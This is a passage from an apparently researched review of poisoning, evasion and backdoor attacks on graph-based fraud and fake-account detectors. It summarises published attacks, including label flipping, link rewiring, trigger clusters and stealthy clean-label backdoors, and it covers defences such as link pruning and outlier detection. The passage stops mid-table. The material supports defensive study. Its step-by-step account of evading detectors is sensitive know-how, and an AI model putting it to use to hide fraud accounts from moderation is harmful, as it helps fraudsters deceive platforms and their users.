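The damage depended heavily on which labels the attacker flipped. Accuracy hardly fell when Liu and colleagues flipped labels at random or flipped those of the best-connected items. Hiding the correct labels of the unlabelled items from the attacker gave little protection, because the attacker could run label propagation and use its predictions instead.

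These results provide little evidence about fake accounts. Liu and colleagues built the graph from similarities between items, so it contained no friendships or transactions. Their attack was also designed to ruin overall accuracy, which an operator would notice. They mention that their formula could describe targeted poisoning, but they didn't test this.

Later attacks were designed for graph neural networks. Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs*, re-examined them and found that the earlier studies had simulated an unrealistic operator. They list six flaws:

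- The operator had many more labels for tuning the model than for training it, for example 500 and 140.
- The studies didn't report how much results varied between random splits of the data.
- They attacked only models without a defence.
- Every class had the same number of labelled examples, whatever its real frequency.
- The operator kept the default training settings, which suited clean labels.
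- The labels for tuning were all correct.

Most of the corrections helped the operator. Trying 20 combinations of settings recovered much of the lost accuracy. *Adversarial Label Poisoning Attack on Graph Neural Networks via Label Propagation* had reported the best results, but its attack then did no better than random flips when it changed 5% or 15% of the labels. An operator who can't trust the training labels has no reason to trust the tuning labels either, and corrupting those too made all the attacks stronger. With every correction in place, the strongest earlier attack was about 9% less effective on Cora-ML, a standard network of scientific papers linked by citations.

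Lingam and colleagues then built stronger attacks. Their best one replaces the neural network with a simplified linear version, in which every prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. The attacker can therefore calculate in advance how much each flip would hurt the predictions. If the attacker also fixes the false label each item would get, the best plan is to rank the flips by harm and make as many of the most harmful ones as the budget allows.

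The table shows results on two larger citation networks. OGBN-ArXiv has about 169,000 papers, and CoraFull sorts its papers into 70 classes.

| Network | Labels changed | Accuracy after random flips | Accuracy after chosen flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OGBN-ArXiv | 1% | 67.1% | 64.3% |
| OGBN-ArXiv | 3% | 67.1% | 62.2% |
| OGBN-ArXiv | 5% | 66.9% | 48.2% |
| CoraFull | 5% | 57.0% | 56.0% |
| CoraFull | 15% | 54.7% | 44.0% |
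| CoraFull | 30% | 51.3% | 27.9% |

At a 5% poisoning rate, the attack lowered accuracy by almost 19 percentage points on one network and by one point on the other, so the rate alone is not enough to predict the damage. Much smaller graphs can be very fragile. In a sample of 93 papers with 19 training labels, the researchers tried every possible single flip, and the worst one, which changed about 5% of the training labels, reduced average accuracy from 81% to 64%.

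The attacks often worked better when they could only swap labels between two classes. Attackers with more options tended to find label flips that damaged the simplified model but not the real one, especially after the operator had tuned the real model's settings. This is a concern for moderation because detectors often have just two classes, such as "fraud" and "normal".

Comparing labels across links may not reveal the attack either, because the false labels barely changed how often linked papers had the same label. Bissessur and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that defences against label poisoning of graph networks were still scarce and that most existing methods assume random mistakes. Work on certified robustness, such as *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024), seeks to prove that a limited number of false labels can't change a prediction.

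All of these studies measure average accuracy across the graph, but the ring wants to protect particular sellers, as in the worked example with two false labels. The experiments don't establish how many false labels the ring would need to do that on a real network.

### Changing links

The ring may find it easier to change its links than its labels. Wang and Gong gave the attacker 100 fraud accounts to protect and let it add or delete up to 20 links for each. The attacker looks for changes that give all 100 accounts negative scores at the lowest total cost.

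The researchers tested three ways of setting the cost. One charged the same for every change, and another drew prices at random from 1 to 10. The most realistic charged by the type of link:

- 1 for a link between two of the attacker's own fraud accounts
- 10 for a link to one of 100 normal accounts that the attacker had already hijacked
- 100 for a link to any other normal account, whose owner the attacker would have to persuade, bribe or hack

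These prices are only relative and don't represent money.

Finding the exact cheapest plan is impractical because every link can affect every score. The algorithm instead lets each link be partly present, with a value between 0 and 1. It alternates between updating the scores and adjusting the links, then rounds each value to 0 (no link) or 1 (link).

Before the attack, the detector caught all 100 accounts on each of four networks. The table shows the share it missed after the attack when the researchers picked the 100 accounts at random. In the "simple rewiring" column, the attacker used no optimisation. It deleted links to other fraud accounts and used any remaining changes to add links to random normal accounts.

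| Network | Average links per account | Simple rewiring | Optimised, equal costs | Optimised, costs by type of link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 44 | 39% | 78% | 60% |
| Enron email | 11 | 67% | 100% | 89% |
| Epinions reviewers | 21 | 73% | 98% | 92% |
| Twitter | 25 | 40% | 85% | 82% |

Groups of fraud accounts were usually easier to protect from detection when their members were linked to one another or close to normal users. In half of the 36 combinations of network, group and cost, the optimised attack raised the missed-fraud rate from 0 to above 90%. It was least effective on Facebook, where 20 changes affect a smaller share of an account's neighbourhood.

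Simple rewiring is more worrying for an operator because it requires no mathematics and no knowledge of the detector, though it depends on random users accepting the links.

When costs depended on the type of link, the Facebook attack made 1,891 changes at a total cost of 19,342, or about 10 each, so most of the new links probably went to the hijacked accounts. If nearly all of them did, each hijacked account gained about 19 links to fraud accounts, which an operator might notice.

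On Epinions, an attacker who knew only 20% of the normal accounts and the links among them, plus all of its own accounts, did nearly as well as one who knew the whole graph. A bad guess at the weight also did limited harm to the attack. An attacker who planned with a weight of 0.5 when the true value was 0.01 still got 88% of the accounts through.

The attack was weaker against graph neural networks. In one test on the Facebook network, the changed links made score propagation miss 94% of the accounts. The same links made a GCN miss 54%, up from 5% without an attack. Nettack, an attack designed for GCNs, made the GCN miss 64% of the accounts and propagation miss 22%. An operator could run both detectors and investigate any account that either one flags, though Wang and Gong didn't test an attacker who plans against both.

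### Adding nodes after training

In *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, Choi, Kim and Whang (2025) studied groups of fraudsters who add new nodes around their existing ones. This is an evasion attack because it happens after the detector is trained.

The nodes in the three datasets were 45,900 Yelp reviews, 16,488 news articles and 122,792 medical insurance claims, so the attacker adds reviews, articles or claims rather than accounts. The attacker tries to make the detector classify a group's spam reviews, fake news or fraudulent claims as normal.

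The MonTi attack chooses the features and links of all the new nodes together. The number of new nodes is limited to roughly 5% of the number of nodes in the target group and its direct neighbours for reviews and news, and 20% for insurance, with at least one new node in each case. The attacker knows the graph and some labels but not the detector, so it plans the attack using its own graph convolutional network (GCN) as a substitute.

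The table shows the share of fraud that three detectors missed before and after the attack. All three are graph neural networks built to cope with fraudsters who link themselves to honest users.

| Detector | Spam reviews | Fake news | Insurance fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE-GNN | 30% → 56% | 48% → 88% | 16% → 19% |
| PC-GNN | 59% → 94% | 56% → 89% | 16% → 20% |
| GAGA | 28% → 30% | 22% → 41% | 16% → 27% |

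Several of these detectors performed poorly even without an attack. PC-GNN already missed more than half of the fake reviews and fake news, so the added nodes account for only part of its 94% and 89% figures. The attack had little effect on insurance fraud detection for two of the three detectors, even though the attacker could add proportionally more nodes there.

GAGA resisted the attack best on reviews and news. CARE-GNN and PC-GNN try to filter out suspicious neighbours one at a time, whereas GAGA combines neighbours in groups. The difference was largest for big fraud groups. When a fake news group and its neighbours numbered more than 1,000 nodes, the attack raised the share that CARE-GNN missed from 55% to 99% and the share that GAGA missed from 29% to 56%. For groups with at most ten nodes, the share that CARE-GNN missed rose only from 48% to 59%.

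A detector with a low miss rate after this attack may still be vulnerable. CARE-GNN missed 32% when Choi and colleagues planned the attack on reviews directly against it, and 56% when they planned it against the simpler GCN. Knowing the real detector should help an attacker, so MonTi probably failed to find the best attack in the harder case of planning against CARE-GNN. A better search might also do more damage to GAGA.

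MonTi can choose any features within the range of the original data. A news article's features are 768 numbers that a program computes from the article, and there may be no real article that produces the numbers MonTi chooses. In one test, the researchers gave the new nodes the features of randomly chosen real articles and optimised only the links. CARE-GNN's missed share still rose from 48% to 78%, but GAGA's rose only from 22% to 26%. The success against GAGA therefore depended heavily on features that a real attacker might not be able to produce.

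In the news dataset, two articles are linked if several of the same users tweeted both. An attacker can't add that link directly but could create it by having a few fake accounts tweet both articles. In the insurance data, experts defined which relationships count as links, and a fraudster may have to involve a real doctor or agent to create one.

If the operator retrains on the enlarged graph and the new nodes get "normal" labels, the evasion attack becomes a poisoning attack. A ring that always adds the same small pattern of nodes could then make that pattern a backdoor trigger.

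### How real platforms differ from the test graphs

In three of the four networks that Wang and Gong used, the fraud accounts were artificial. The researchers copied all the normal accounts with their links, labelled the copies fraudulent and added 10,000 random links between the copies and the originals. Half of the accounts were therefore fraudulent, and their neighbourhoods looked exactly like normal ones. The fraud accounts in the Twitter network were real accounts that Twitter had suspended, so this network is closer to an operator's situation.

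Modelling fake links as random also leaves out refused requests. *More Efficient Sybil Detection Mechanisms Leveraging Resistance of Users to Attack* (Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan, 2025) includes them in its simulations by dividing users into those who accept fake accounts' requests and those who refuse. If one user in five accepts, an account that needs 20 new links to strangers must send about 100 requests. The roughly 80 refusals can give the account away, because platforms can check for a low acceptance rate as an early sign of a fake account. An attacker can reduce refusals by targeting people who have accepted requests from other fake accounts.

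Score propagation assumes that most links join accounts of the same kind, and these simulations also cast doubt on that assumption. It often fails on real networks, where careless users link to many fakes. A detector may then perform badly even before an attack, and each additional link from a fraud account to a normal one makes the fraud accounts harder to separate.

Production systems may also use labels differently. According to Wang and colleagues, SybilRank and Íntegro, the two methods associated with Tuenti, start only from accounts labelled normal, so labelling an honest user as fraudulent would not directly affect the scores. A false "normal" label would be more useful to an attacker, since all other accounts get their trust from the accounts with that label.

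In both methods, an account also divides the trust it passes on among its neighbours. A hijacked account with 100 links can give each neighbour only a small share, whereas in the worked example every neighbour receives the full *w* times the account's score. Dividing trust should make it harder for one hijacked account to protect many fakes. But the links that Wang and Gong planned against score propagation also made a method of this general type miss 92% of a connected group on the Facebook network.

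Íntegro also predicts which honest users are likely to have linked to a fake account and gives their links less weight. Wang and colleagues object that many honest users fit this description, so the method weakens many genuine links too.

Facebook's detector for abusive accounts differs more, because it learns from averages over an account's neighbours instead of spreading labels along links. If an established account has 48 honest friends, adding two fake ones makes them only 4% of the average. A new account with three links is more like the ring's seller, whose two fake neighbours outnumbered the fraudster. Accounts with few links are therefore the easiest to disguise, and a ring whose sellers have just been banned will have many such accounts.

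Facebook's detector also learned from far more labels than Wang and Gong used. They had 200 labelled accounts on their smaller networks and 6,000 on Twitter, while Facebook had 240,000 human labels and more than 30 million approximate ones. Changing 5% of the human labels would mean corrupting 12,000 decisions by trained reviewers, so an attack on overall accuracy like those on citation networks is unlikely to come from outside. But 240,000 labels are very few for a network with billions of users, and most accounts will have no labelled neighbours. If a ring gets a few false labels into its own part of the graph, there may be no correct labels nearby to offset them.

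The best evidence that graph detectors work on real networks comes from Wang and colleagues, who applied an improved form of score propagation to 3.5 million users of the Chinese network Sina Weibo. They checked the results by hand and found that 95% of the 100,000 most suspicious accounts were fake. This doesn't settle whether graph detectors withstand a ring like the one in the worked example, because accounts pushed just below zero would not have been among those 100,000.

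## Linked fake accounts as a trigger

False labels and fake links can protect seller accounts that the fraud ring already runs, but the marketplace can still ban those accounts for other reasons. A graph backdoor triggered by a small cluster of linked accounts would also protect seller accounts that the ring hasn't opened yet.

The attack takes four steps:

1. The ring designs a trigger, for example three fake accounts with a set pattern of links between them and set features in their profiles.
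2. It links copies of the trigger to some accounts in the training data. These accounts, called poisoned nodes, carry the label "normal", although in most designs they really belong to another class.
3. The operator trains its detector on the whole graph, and the detector learns to associate the cluster with "normal".
4. The ring opens a new fraudulent seller and links the same kind of cluster to it. The detector lets the seller pass.

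The survey *Graph Neural Backdoor* (Yang, Li and Li, 2024) describes this kind of data poisoning as the main way to plant a backdoor in a graph neural network. An attacker can also tamper with the model itself if the operator outsources the training or downloads a ready-made model.

### How a detector learns a cluster

Suppose a detector uses two numbers, each averaged over a seller and the accounts linked to it. One is the complaint rate *c*. The other, *r*, is the number of listings in an obscure product category that honest shops never use. The detector calculates

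score = *c* − *w·r*

and flags any seller that scores above 0.6. In clean data *r* is always zero, so the weight *w* makes no difference and training has no reason to move it from zero.

The ring's seller has a complaint rate of 80% and is linked to a known fraudster whose complaint rate is 90%. The ring adds three fake accounts, each with a complaint rate of 80% and one listing in the obscure category. Across the five accounts, the average complaint rate *c* is 0.82, and the share with a listing in the obscure category, *r*, is 0.6. With *w* at zero, the score is 0.82 and the detector catches the seller.

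Suppose the training data contain several sellers like this one, with the same kind of cluster and the false label "normal". Their complaint rates point to fraud, so the detector can match their labels only by raising *w* above 0.37. If training sets *w* to 0.5, the ring's new seller scores 0.52 and passes. Honest shops have an *r* of zero, so their scores don't change, and neither does accuracy on clean data.

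The fake accounts here have very high complaint rates and don't improve the seller's average. They would be useless against a detector trained on clean data, unlike the well-behaved fake shops in the earlier graph neural network example, which helped the seller without any poisoning.

The trigger has less effect on accounts with many links. If the seller had 46 other neighbours, the three fake accounts would raise *r* to only 0.06 and lower the score by 0.03. The ring could compensate by giving each fake account ten obscure listings instead of one, which would bring *r* back to 0.6. But an account with that many obscure listings is easier to spot. Much of the research on graph backdoors has been about getting a strong effect from a trigger that looks ordinary.

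### The two-level objective

The ring in this example chose its trigger by hand. Most published attacks calculate one instead. Let *vᵢ* be a node with its surroundings, *gᵢ* the trigger made for it, *vᵢ* + *gᵢ* the node with the trigger attached, and *t* the label that the attacker wants. *L* measures the model's error. The attacker chooses the poisoned nodes and the triggers to minimise

Σ *L*(*f*(*vᵢ* + *gᵢ*; *θ*\*), *t*), summed over unlabelled nodes

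where *θ*\* stands for the parameters that the operator's training would produce, which are those that minimise

Σ *L*(*f*(*vᵢ*; *θ*), *yᵢ*), summed over honestly labelled nodes, + Σ *L*(*f*(*vᵢ* + *gᵢ*; *θ*), *t*), summed over poisoned nodes

The second formula describes ordinary training on a mixture of clean and poisoned data. The first measures how well the trigger works on the resulting model, using unlabelled nodes as a stand-in for accounts that don't exist yet. The attacker must also stay within limits on the number of poisoned nodes and the size of each trigger.

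The two levels depend on each other, because every change to the trigger changes the model the operator would end up with. Solving the problem exactly would mean retraining a model after each change. The attack on Dawid-Skene had the same difficulty. Graph attackers usually train a substitute model for a few steps, improve the trigger slightly against it, and repeat. They need the training graph and its labels, but not the operator's model.

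### From one fixed pattern to a trigger for each target

The earliest design, from *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021), used a random pattern of links as the trigger, without any optimisation. One of the paper's tests was on fake-user detection, with 1,481 labelled Twitter users. For each user, the detector examined a network of the user, their followers, the accounts they followed and the links among all of these. It labelled the whole network "fake" or "genuine".

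These networks had 63 accounts on average. To insert the trigger, the researchers picked 13 accounts in a network at random and replaced the links among them with the trigger's pattern. They did this to 5% of the training networks, about 49, and labelled them "genuine". The backdoored detector then classified 82% of fake users whose networks contained the trigger as genuine, while its accuracy on clean data fell from 71% to 69%.

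Part of that success did not depend on the backdoor, because a detector trained on clean data accepted 19% of fake users without a trigger and 24% with one. In a similar test on Bitcoin transactions, the attack succeeded 78% of the time, but the clean detector misclassified 40% of the same transactions.

The exact pattern mattered little. When the researchers generated a new random trigger for every network, the success rate was still 81%. When they placed the trigger on accounts that already had many links to one another, the rate fell to 28%. The detector had probably learned that an unusually dense cluster of links means "genuine". If so, searching the graph for copies of one particular shape would not expose the attack.

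A real attacker would struggle to insert this trigger because it requires adding and deleting links between other people's accounts. Zhang, Jia and colleagues suggest that malicious users could supply poisoned graphs when an operator crowdsources its training data. That would get the trigger into the training data, but a fake user who later wants to pass as genuine would still have to rearrange the links among its contacts.

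Xi, Pang and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Backdoor*, replaced the fixed pattern with a generator, a small neural network that takes the target's part of the graph as input and produces links and features to suit it. On a network of 5,664 Bitcoin transactions, their attack, GTA, succeeded 89.7% of the time and lowered accuracy on the remaining transactions by 0.9 percentage points. A single optimised trigger for all targets succeeded 68.6% of the time, and a simpler one in which every node was linked to every other succeeded 52.1% of the time. On a network of Facebook pages, GTA's success rate was 69.1%.

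The attack in the Bitcoin experiment may have made legitimate transactions look illicit rather than hiding fraud. Xi and colleagues always made the smallest class the attacker's target, and in fraud data the smallest class is usually the fraudulent one.

In GTA, the attacker tampers with a ready-made model and gets the operator to build on it, again without false labels from a crowd. Later researchers adapted GTA to data poisoning, and their versions are the ones that matter for crowdsourced labels.

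### Fewer poisoned nodes and less conspicuous triggers

In *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2023) found two weaknesses in the earlier designs. The first was that they needed many poisoned nodes. On OGB-arxiv, a network of 169,343 scientific papers linked by citations, the data-poisoning version of GTA succeeded 94.8% of the time with 2,400 poisoned nodes, but only 37.4% with 80. The success rate for a version of the random trigger fell from 75.5% to almost zero with the same reduction.

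The second weakness was that the trigger nodes looked nothing like the nodes they were attached to. Linked accounts usually have something in common, so a link between two very different ones is suspicious. Cutting the 10% of links that joined the least similar nodes reduced GTA's success rate from 94.8% to 1.4%.

The UGBA attack groups unlabelled nodes with similar features and positions, then poisons typical members of each group, so that a few examples teach the model a rule that holds widely. It also avoids nodes with many links, because a false label on one would spoil the predictions for its neighbours, and the operator might notice the loss of accuracy.

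To make the triggers less conspicuous, UGBA adds a penalty to the attacker's objective:

Σ max(0, *T* − similarity), summed over all links inside or attached to a trigger

A link between two nodes adds no penalty if their cosine similarity is above the threshold *T*. Below *T*, the penalty grows as the nodes become less similar. Cosine similarity compares the direction of two feature vectors and ignores their magnitude.

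UGBA succeeded 96.6% of the time on OGB-arxiv with three nodes in each trigger and 160 poisoned nodes. Clean accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 65.5% for a model trained without poison. After removing links between dissimilar nodes, the attack still succeeded 93.1% of the time. On Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers, it succeeded 97% of the time with ten poisoned nodes. These figures are averages over three types of graph neural network, although the attacker had designed the attack using only one of them.

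The 160 nodes are about 0.1% of the OGB-arxiv graph, but the attacker supplied roughly 1% of all the labels because only about a tenth of the nodes had labels. On Cora, the attacker's share of the labels was around 4%.

Backdoors also did better than attacks that don't change the training data. Dai and colleagues compared UGBA with two evasion attacks that add nodes after training. On OGB-arxiv, against a detector that cut links between dissimilar nodes, the evasion attacks succeeded about 66% of the time and UGBA succeeded 94% of the time.

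*Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) showed that UGBA also had a flaw. Cosine similarity ignores magnitude, so UGBA's generator could satisfy the penalty while giving the trigger nodes enormous feature values, like the fake accounts with ten obscure listings. Such values make a trigger powerful, but an ordinary outlier detector can find them. When the researchers trained one on the poisoned graph and removed the 3% of nodes it ranked as most unusual, the success rates of GTA and UGBA fell from about 90% to zero.

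Their replacement, DPGBA, trains its trigger generator against a detector that learns to tell trigger nodes from typical real ones. The generator learns to make triggers that the detector misclassifies as real. Models learn ordinary-looking triggers less easily, so the objective includes two further terms to strengthen their effect. One pushes the model to represent all poisoned nodes similarly, and the other moves that representation towards the target class. DPGBA succeeded at least 90% of the time on four networks, even when the operator removed outliers.

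The disguise may make the attack less effective. For OGB-arxiv, the researchers allowed 565 poisoned nodes, over three times as many as in the UGBA study. With that many and no defence, DPGBA had a 95.1% attack success rate, compared with 98.2% for UGBA.

### Triggers with correct labels

All these data-poisoning attacks put a false label on each poisoned node. In a clean-label version, the ring would attach the clusters to honest shops that reviewers correctly label "normal".

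Poisoning only correctly labelled nodes is harder because the model can learn their labels without the trigger. If a fraudulent seller is labelled "normal", only the cluster of fake accounts explains the label, but an honest shop also has good reviews and respectable neighbours. Zhang, Ma and Dai (2026), in *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, adapted the older attacks to poison only correctly labelled nodes. On Pubmed, a citation network of 19,717 papers, success rates with 100 poisoned nodes were 22% for random triggers, 38% for GTA, 64% for DPGBA and 71% for UGBA. Tripling the number of poisoned nodes barely changed these rates.

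They then checked which neighbours the models relied on. On Cora, trigger nodes made up only 42% of the three most important neighbours of UGBA's poisoned nodes, and less for the other attacks. Zhang, Ma and Dai also prove a limit on how likely a triggered node is to get the target label:

probability ≤ 2*d* · exp(−*k*(1 − *γ*)²*D*² / (2*dS*²))

Here *k* is the number of links the node has, *γ* is the trigger's share of the important neighbours, *D* is the distance between the average features of the two classes, *d* is the number of features and *S* is the largest value a feature can take. The limit falls as the node gains links and rises as the trigger becomes more important, which matches the example with 46 extra neighbours. But the limit is very loose. Pubmed has 500 features, so the formula gives no useful limit until the exponential part drops below 1 in 1,000.

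Zhang, Ma and Dai's attack, BA-Logic, trains the trigger generator to make the model rely on the trigger as well as to change the predicted label. It poisons nodes in the target class that a clean model classifies with low confidence, because they have fewer typical features for the model to rely on instead of the trigger. They report that it beats the older attacks when all labels are correct.

Other clean-label attacks hide the trigger in a node's own features instead of in linked accounts. Xing, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A clean-label graph backdoor attack method in node classification task*, copied the strongest features of the best-connected node in the target class into other nodes of that class. At a 4% poisoning rate, the average success rate ranged from 88% to 99% across four networks. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Clean-Label Graph Backdoor Attack in the Node Classification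 Task*, optimised the feature values instead of copying them. They changed 5% of the features in 1% to 2% of the training nodes and achieved success rates of 94% to 100%, depending on the network and the model.

In whole-graph classification, *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (2025) uses a particular kind of node as the trigger and leaves all links unchanged.

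A ring could carry out a feature attack without fake links by editing the profiles of its own honest shops. An operator who looks only for suspicious clusters would miss this attack. The following comparison of the main designs assumes no defence is in place.

| Attack | Data | Trigger | Poisoned examples | Success rate | Clean accuracy without and with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Jia and colleagues | 1,481 Twitter users | Random links among 13 accounts | 5% of training networks | 82% | 71%, 69% |
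| GTA, Xi and colleagues | 5,664 Bitcoin transactions | Links and features made for each target | None, as the attacker alters the model | 90% | 96.3%, 95.4% |
| UGBA, Dai and colleagues | 169,343 papers | Three linked nodes | 160 nodes | 97% | 65.5%, 64.1% |
| DPGBA, Zhang, Dai and colleagues | 169,343 papers | Three linked nodes | 565 nodes | 95% | 65.9%, 65.6% |
| Clean-label, Xia and colleagues | 19,717 papers | 5% of a node's features | 1% of training nodes | 97% | 87.0%, 87.1% |

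The rows aren't a ranking, because the tasks differ. The last three involve classifying papers by subject, with citations as the links. On a platform, users can refuse a connection and accounts can be banned for having suspicious ones, so these experiments leave out much of what would make the attack difficult there.

### Rumours and cybercrime

The test closest to content moderation targets rumour detectors. Some of these detectors judge a post partly by how it spreads, using a tree with the original post at the root and the replies as branches. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attack on Propagation-based Rumor Detectors*, attacked these detectors by adding replies. The attacker can't edit or delete other people's posts, but anyone with a few accounts can reply to them.

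A generator gives each fake reply features similar to those of the comment it answers. The researchers took 5% of the training threads outside the target class, added fake replies equal to 10% of each thread's size and gave the threads the target label. At test time they added replies equal to 20% of a thread's size. On Pheme, a set of 6,425 threads with an average of 31 posts, hiding a typical rumour would take about six fake replies. The attack succeeded 99.3% of the time against a basic graph network, without lowering its accuracy on clean threads. Two specialised rumour detectors were no better at resisting it.

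The success rate was also close to 100% on two other Twitter datasets, but their threads averaged over 200 posts, so each attack would take 40 to 50 replies. In one of these datasets, the target label was "false rumour", so that result shows that an attacker could discredit a post, but not that they could hide one.

The replies existed only as lists of numbers. Jin and colleagues leave it to future work to generate coherent text that would produce those numbers, which may be the hardest part. When they gave the new replies the features of randomly chosen existing posts, the success rate on Pheme fell from 99.3% to 0.5%.

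In *Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors*, Xue, Lai and colleagues (2025) also found that GTA and UGBA became far less effective when the attacker could choose only the links, in this case against a model that computes each node's features from its text. They avoided this problem by combining changes to the target's text with trigger nodes whose text came from a prepared pool, and one trigger node was then enough. However, their attacker distributes a corrupted add-on for a ready-made model and controls how it is trained, which is much more power than a labeller has.

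The fraud-gang attack MonTi was also much less effective against one detector when its new nodes had the features of real articles. Platforms calculate most account features themselves, from an account's age, activity and posts, so success rates from experiments in which the attacker sets those features directly are probably too high for real accounts.

Yang, Li and Han (2024), in *Persistent Clean-Label Backdoor on Graph-Based Semi-supervised Cybercrime Detection*, attacked detectors that learn from a few labelled nodes and many unlabelled ones. Their attack changes only the features of unlabelled nodes, and they report that it lets criminal activity escape detection in several models. Protecting every label would still leave an operator exposed to this kind of attack, because no one labels the poisoned nodes.

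Research in 2026 has continued mostly on general-purpose graphs. *BadImplant* (2026) plants several triggers in one model, each producing a different label. A ring with two such triggers could use one to hide its own sellers and the other to get competitors flagged, though the experiments classify whole graphs rather than accounts. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026) describes attacks on individual nodes as the greater concern for social networks, because attaching a small trigger leaves the graph's overall shape intact. Nobody appears to have published a backdoor attack designed for fraud or social-bot graphs in 2025 or 2026.

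### Where the false labels would come from

Two papers that share an author, Enyan Dai, disagree about whether an attacker could get false labels onto poisoned nodes. Dai and colleagues argue that it would be easy on a social network, because many labels for malicious users come from user reports. Attackers could assign those labels themselves and link fake accounts to the reported users to form the trigger. Zhang, Ma and Dai write that Twitter keeps its fake-account labels in a well-protected internal system, which makes them nearly impossible to alter.

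The two arguments apply at different times. An outsider has little chance of changing a label once the platform has stored it, but may be able to influence the decision that produces it. How much influence an outsider has depends on who supplies the label.

Users can only report accounts as fraudulent, so their reports can't supply the "normal" labels in the ring's plan. They would suit the reverse backdoor, which makes an honest account look fraudulent. The ring would attach its clusters to harmless accounts and report those accounts as fraudulent until the detector associated the cluster with fraud. It could then attach the same kind of cluster to an honest competitor. This works only if the competitor can't refuse the links, as with follows, and the detector takes them into account. Instead of filing false reports, the ring could again use throwaway accounts that the platform correctly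 labels as fraudulent.

Paid workers can answer "normal", but they usually can't choose which accounts they see. In the seven-vote example, two of the seven workers belonged to the ring. If the ring instead made up 5% of all workers, and the platform sent each account to seven random workers with the same accuracies as before, the weighted vote would label about 14% of the ring's poisoned accounts "normal". Honest mistakes alone would produce 3%.

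The remaining 86% would carry the trigger with the correct label, "abusive". The cluster would then appear mostly on accounts labeled abusive, and the detector would learn the opposite of what the ring intended. Even if the ring made up 20% of the workers, only 47% of its poisoned accounts would get the false label. This problem doesn't arise in the graph studies, because they give the target label to every poisoned node.

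The ring would be more effective where raters choose their own items, as volunteers often can, because its members could choose to rate the accounts that carry the trigger. It could also wait to see which of its accounts survived review and link clusters of fake accounts only to those. An operator that records when each link appeared might notice clusters that were linked shortly after a review decision.

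Some "normal" labels aren't assigned by a person, as with Facebook's random sample of accounts it had never acted against. The ring wouldn't have to persuade anyone to label its accounts normal, but random sampling would make it harder to get them into the training data. If an operator sampled one account in 1,000, the ring would need about 160,000 undetected accounts to get 160 of them into the training data, plus three more for each trigger.

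A clean-label attack avoids these difficulties because honest labellers supply the labels it needs. But the ring has to run real shops, and enough of them must end up among the labelled accounts. Which ones get labelled also matters. When Dai and colleagues chose UGBA's poisoned nodes at random instead of selecting typical ones, the attack became less successful and its results varied more from run to run. A ring that can't control which of its accounts receive labels is closer to the random version.

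No published study appears to have tested the whole chain from false reports or ratings, through aggregation and trust scores, to a working trigger. Dai and colleagues use reports to explain why the attack is plausible, but their experiments assign the target label directly to papers and images. The rumour and Twitter experiments also relabel training examples directly. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (2025) lists the need for access to training data and labels as a limitation of current attacks.

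Results from the two fields can't simply be combined. Studies of label aggregation count how many labels an attacker changes, and they favour items on which honest people disagree. A graph backdoor needs false labels on particular nodes, and the most useful nodes for UGBA are typical members of their class, which honest labellers probably find easy to label. The labels an attacker most needs may therefore be the hardest to change. Testing this would require a real account graph with each labeller's individual answers, which none of these graph studies used.

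## Defences for graph-based detectors

The trigger, a cluster of linked fake accounts, has to be in the graph when the operator trains its detector. The operator can therefore look for it before training, train in a way that weakens it, or choose a method with a proven limit on what an attacker can change.

### Cutting links and removing outliers

Link pruning compares the features of the two accounts on each link and cuts links between the least similar pairs. Outlier detection examines accounts individually, using an autoencoder, a network trained to compress each account's features and then rebuild them. The network rebuilds ordinary accounts well because its training data contains many like them, and the operator removes the accounts it rebuilds with the largest errors.

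*Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods against three of the trigger attacks described earlier. The table shows attack success rates on the OGB-arxiv citation network.

| Attack | No defence | Link pruning | Outlier detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 75.3% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| UGBA | 98.8% | 93.1% | 0.01% |
| DPGBA | 95.6% | 90.5% | 93.3% |

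Pruning was less effective on five other networks, where GTA still succeeded 8% to 28% of the time. On OGB-arxiv, pruning lowered clean accuracy by up to 1.8 percentage points, and outlier detection lowered it by about half a point at most.

Some triggers pass both pruning and outlier detection. Suppose the fraud ring's seller has 8 complaints and 2 returns. A fake account with 1 complaint and 9 returns has a cosine similarity of only 0.35 with the seller, so pruning cuts the link. One with 800 complaints and 200 returns has a similarity of exactly 1, because the proportions match, but outlier detection removes it. A fake account with 7 complaints and 3 returns has a similarity of 0.99 and looks ordinary, so it survives both. If three such accounts always appear together in the same arrangement, the detector can still learn that arrangement, and neither filter checks what the detector has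 learned.

Measurements in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) mostly fit this explanation. On OGB-arxiv, clean papers had an average similarity of 0.83 to their neighbours, compared with −0.10 for GTA's trigger nodes and 0.80 for UGBA's. DPGBA's trigger nodes averaged only 0.09, which should have made them easy to prune. But pruning failed against DPGBA in the tests by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, so the two teams may have used different versions of the attack.

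### Explaining each prediction

An operator can also check which part of a graph a prediction depends on. In *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training*, Downer, Wang and Wang (2024) used GNNExplainer, a tool that searches for a small set of nodes and links sufficient to produce the same prediction. In a poisoned graph, that set should be the trigger, but the results were unreliable. In one example the set contained every link of the trigger, and in another all the trigger's nodes but few of its links.

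Downer and colleagues took seven measurements of each graph. These include how confident the model is when given only the part of the graph that GNNExplainer picks out to explain the prediction, how densely linked that part is, and how quickly GNNExplainer finds it. The search should finish sooner on a poisoned graph because a trigger is a simple signal. The operator takes the same measurements on graphs known to be clean and sets a threshold for each where the most extreme quarter of the clean values begins. A training graph that crosses at least two of the seven thresholds counts as poisoned.

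The table shows the resulting F1 scores, on which a perfect detector would get 1.

| Trigger | 10% of graphs poisoned | 20% of graphs poisoned |
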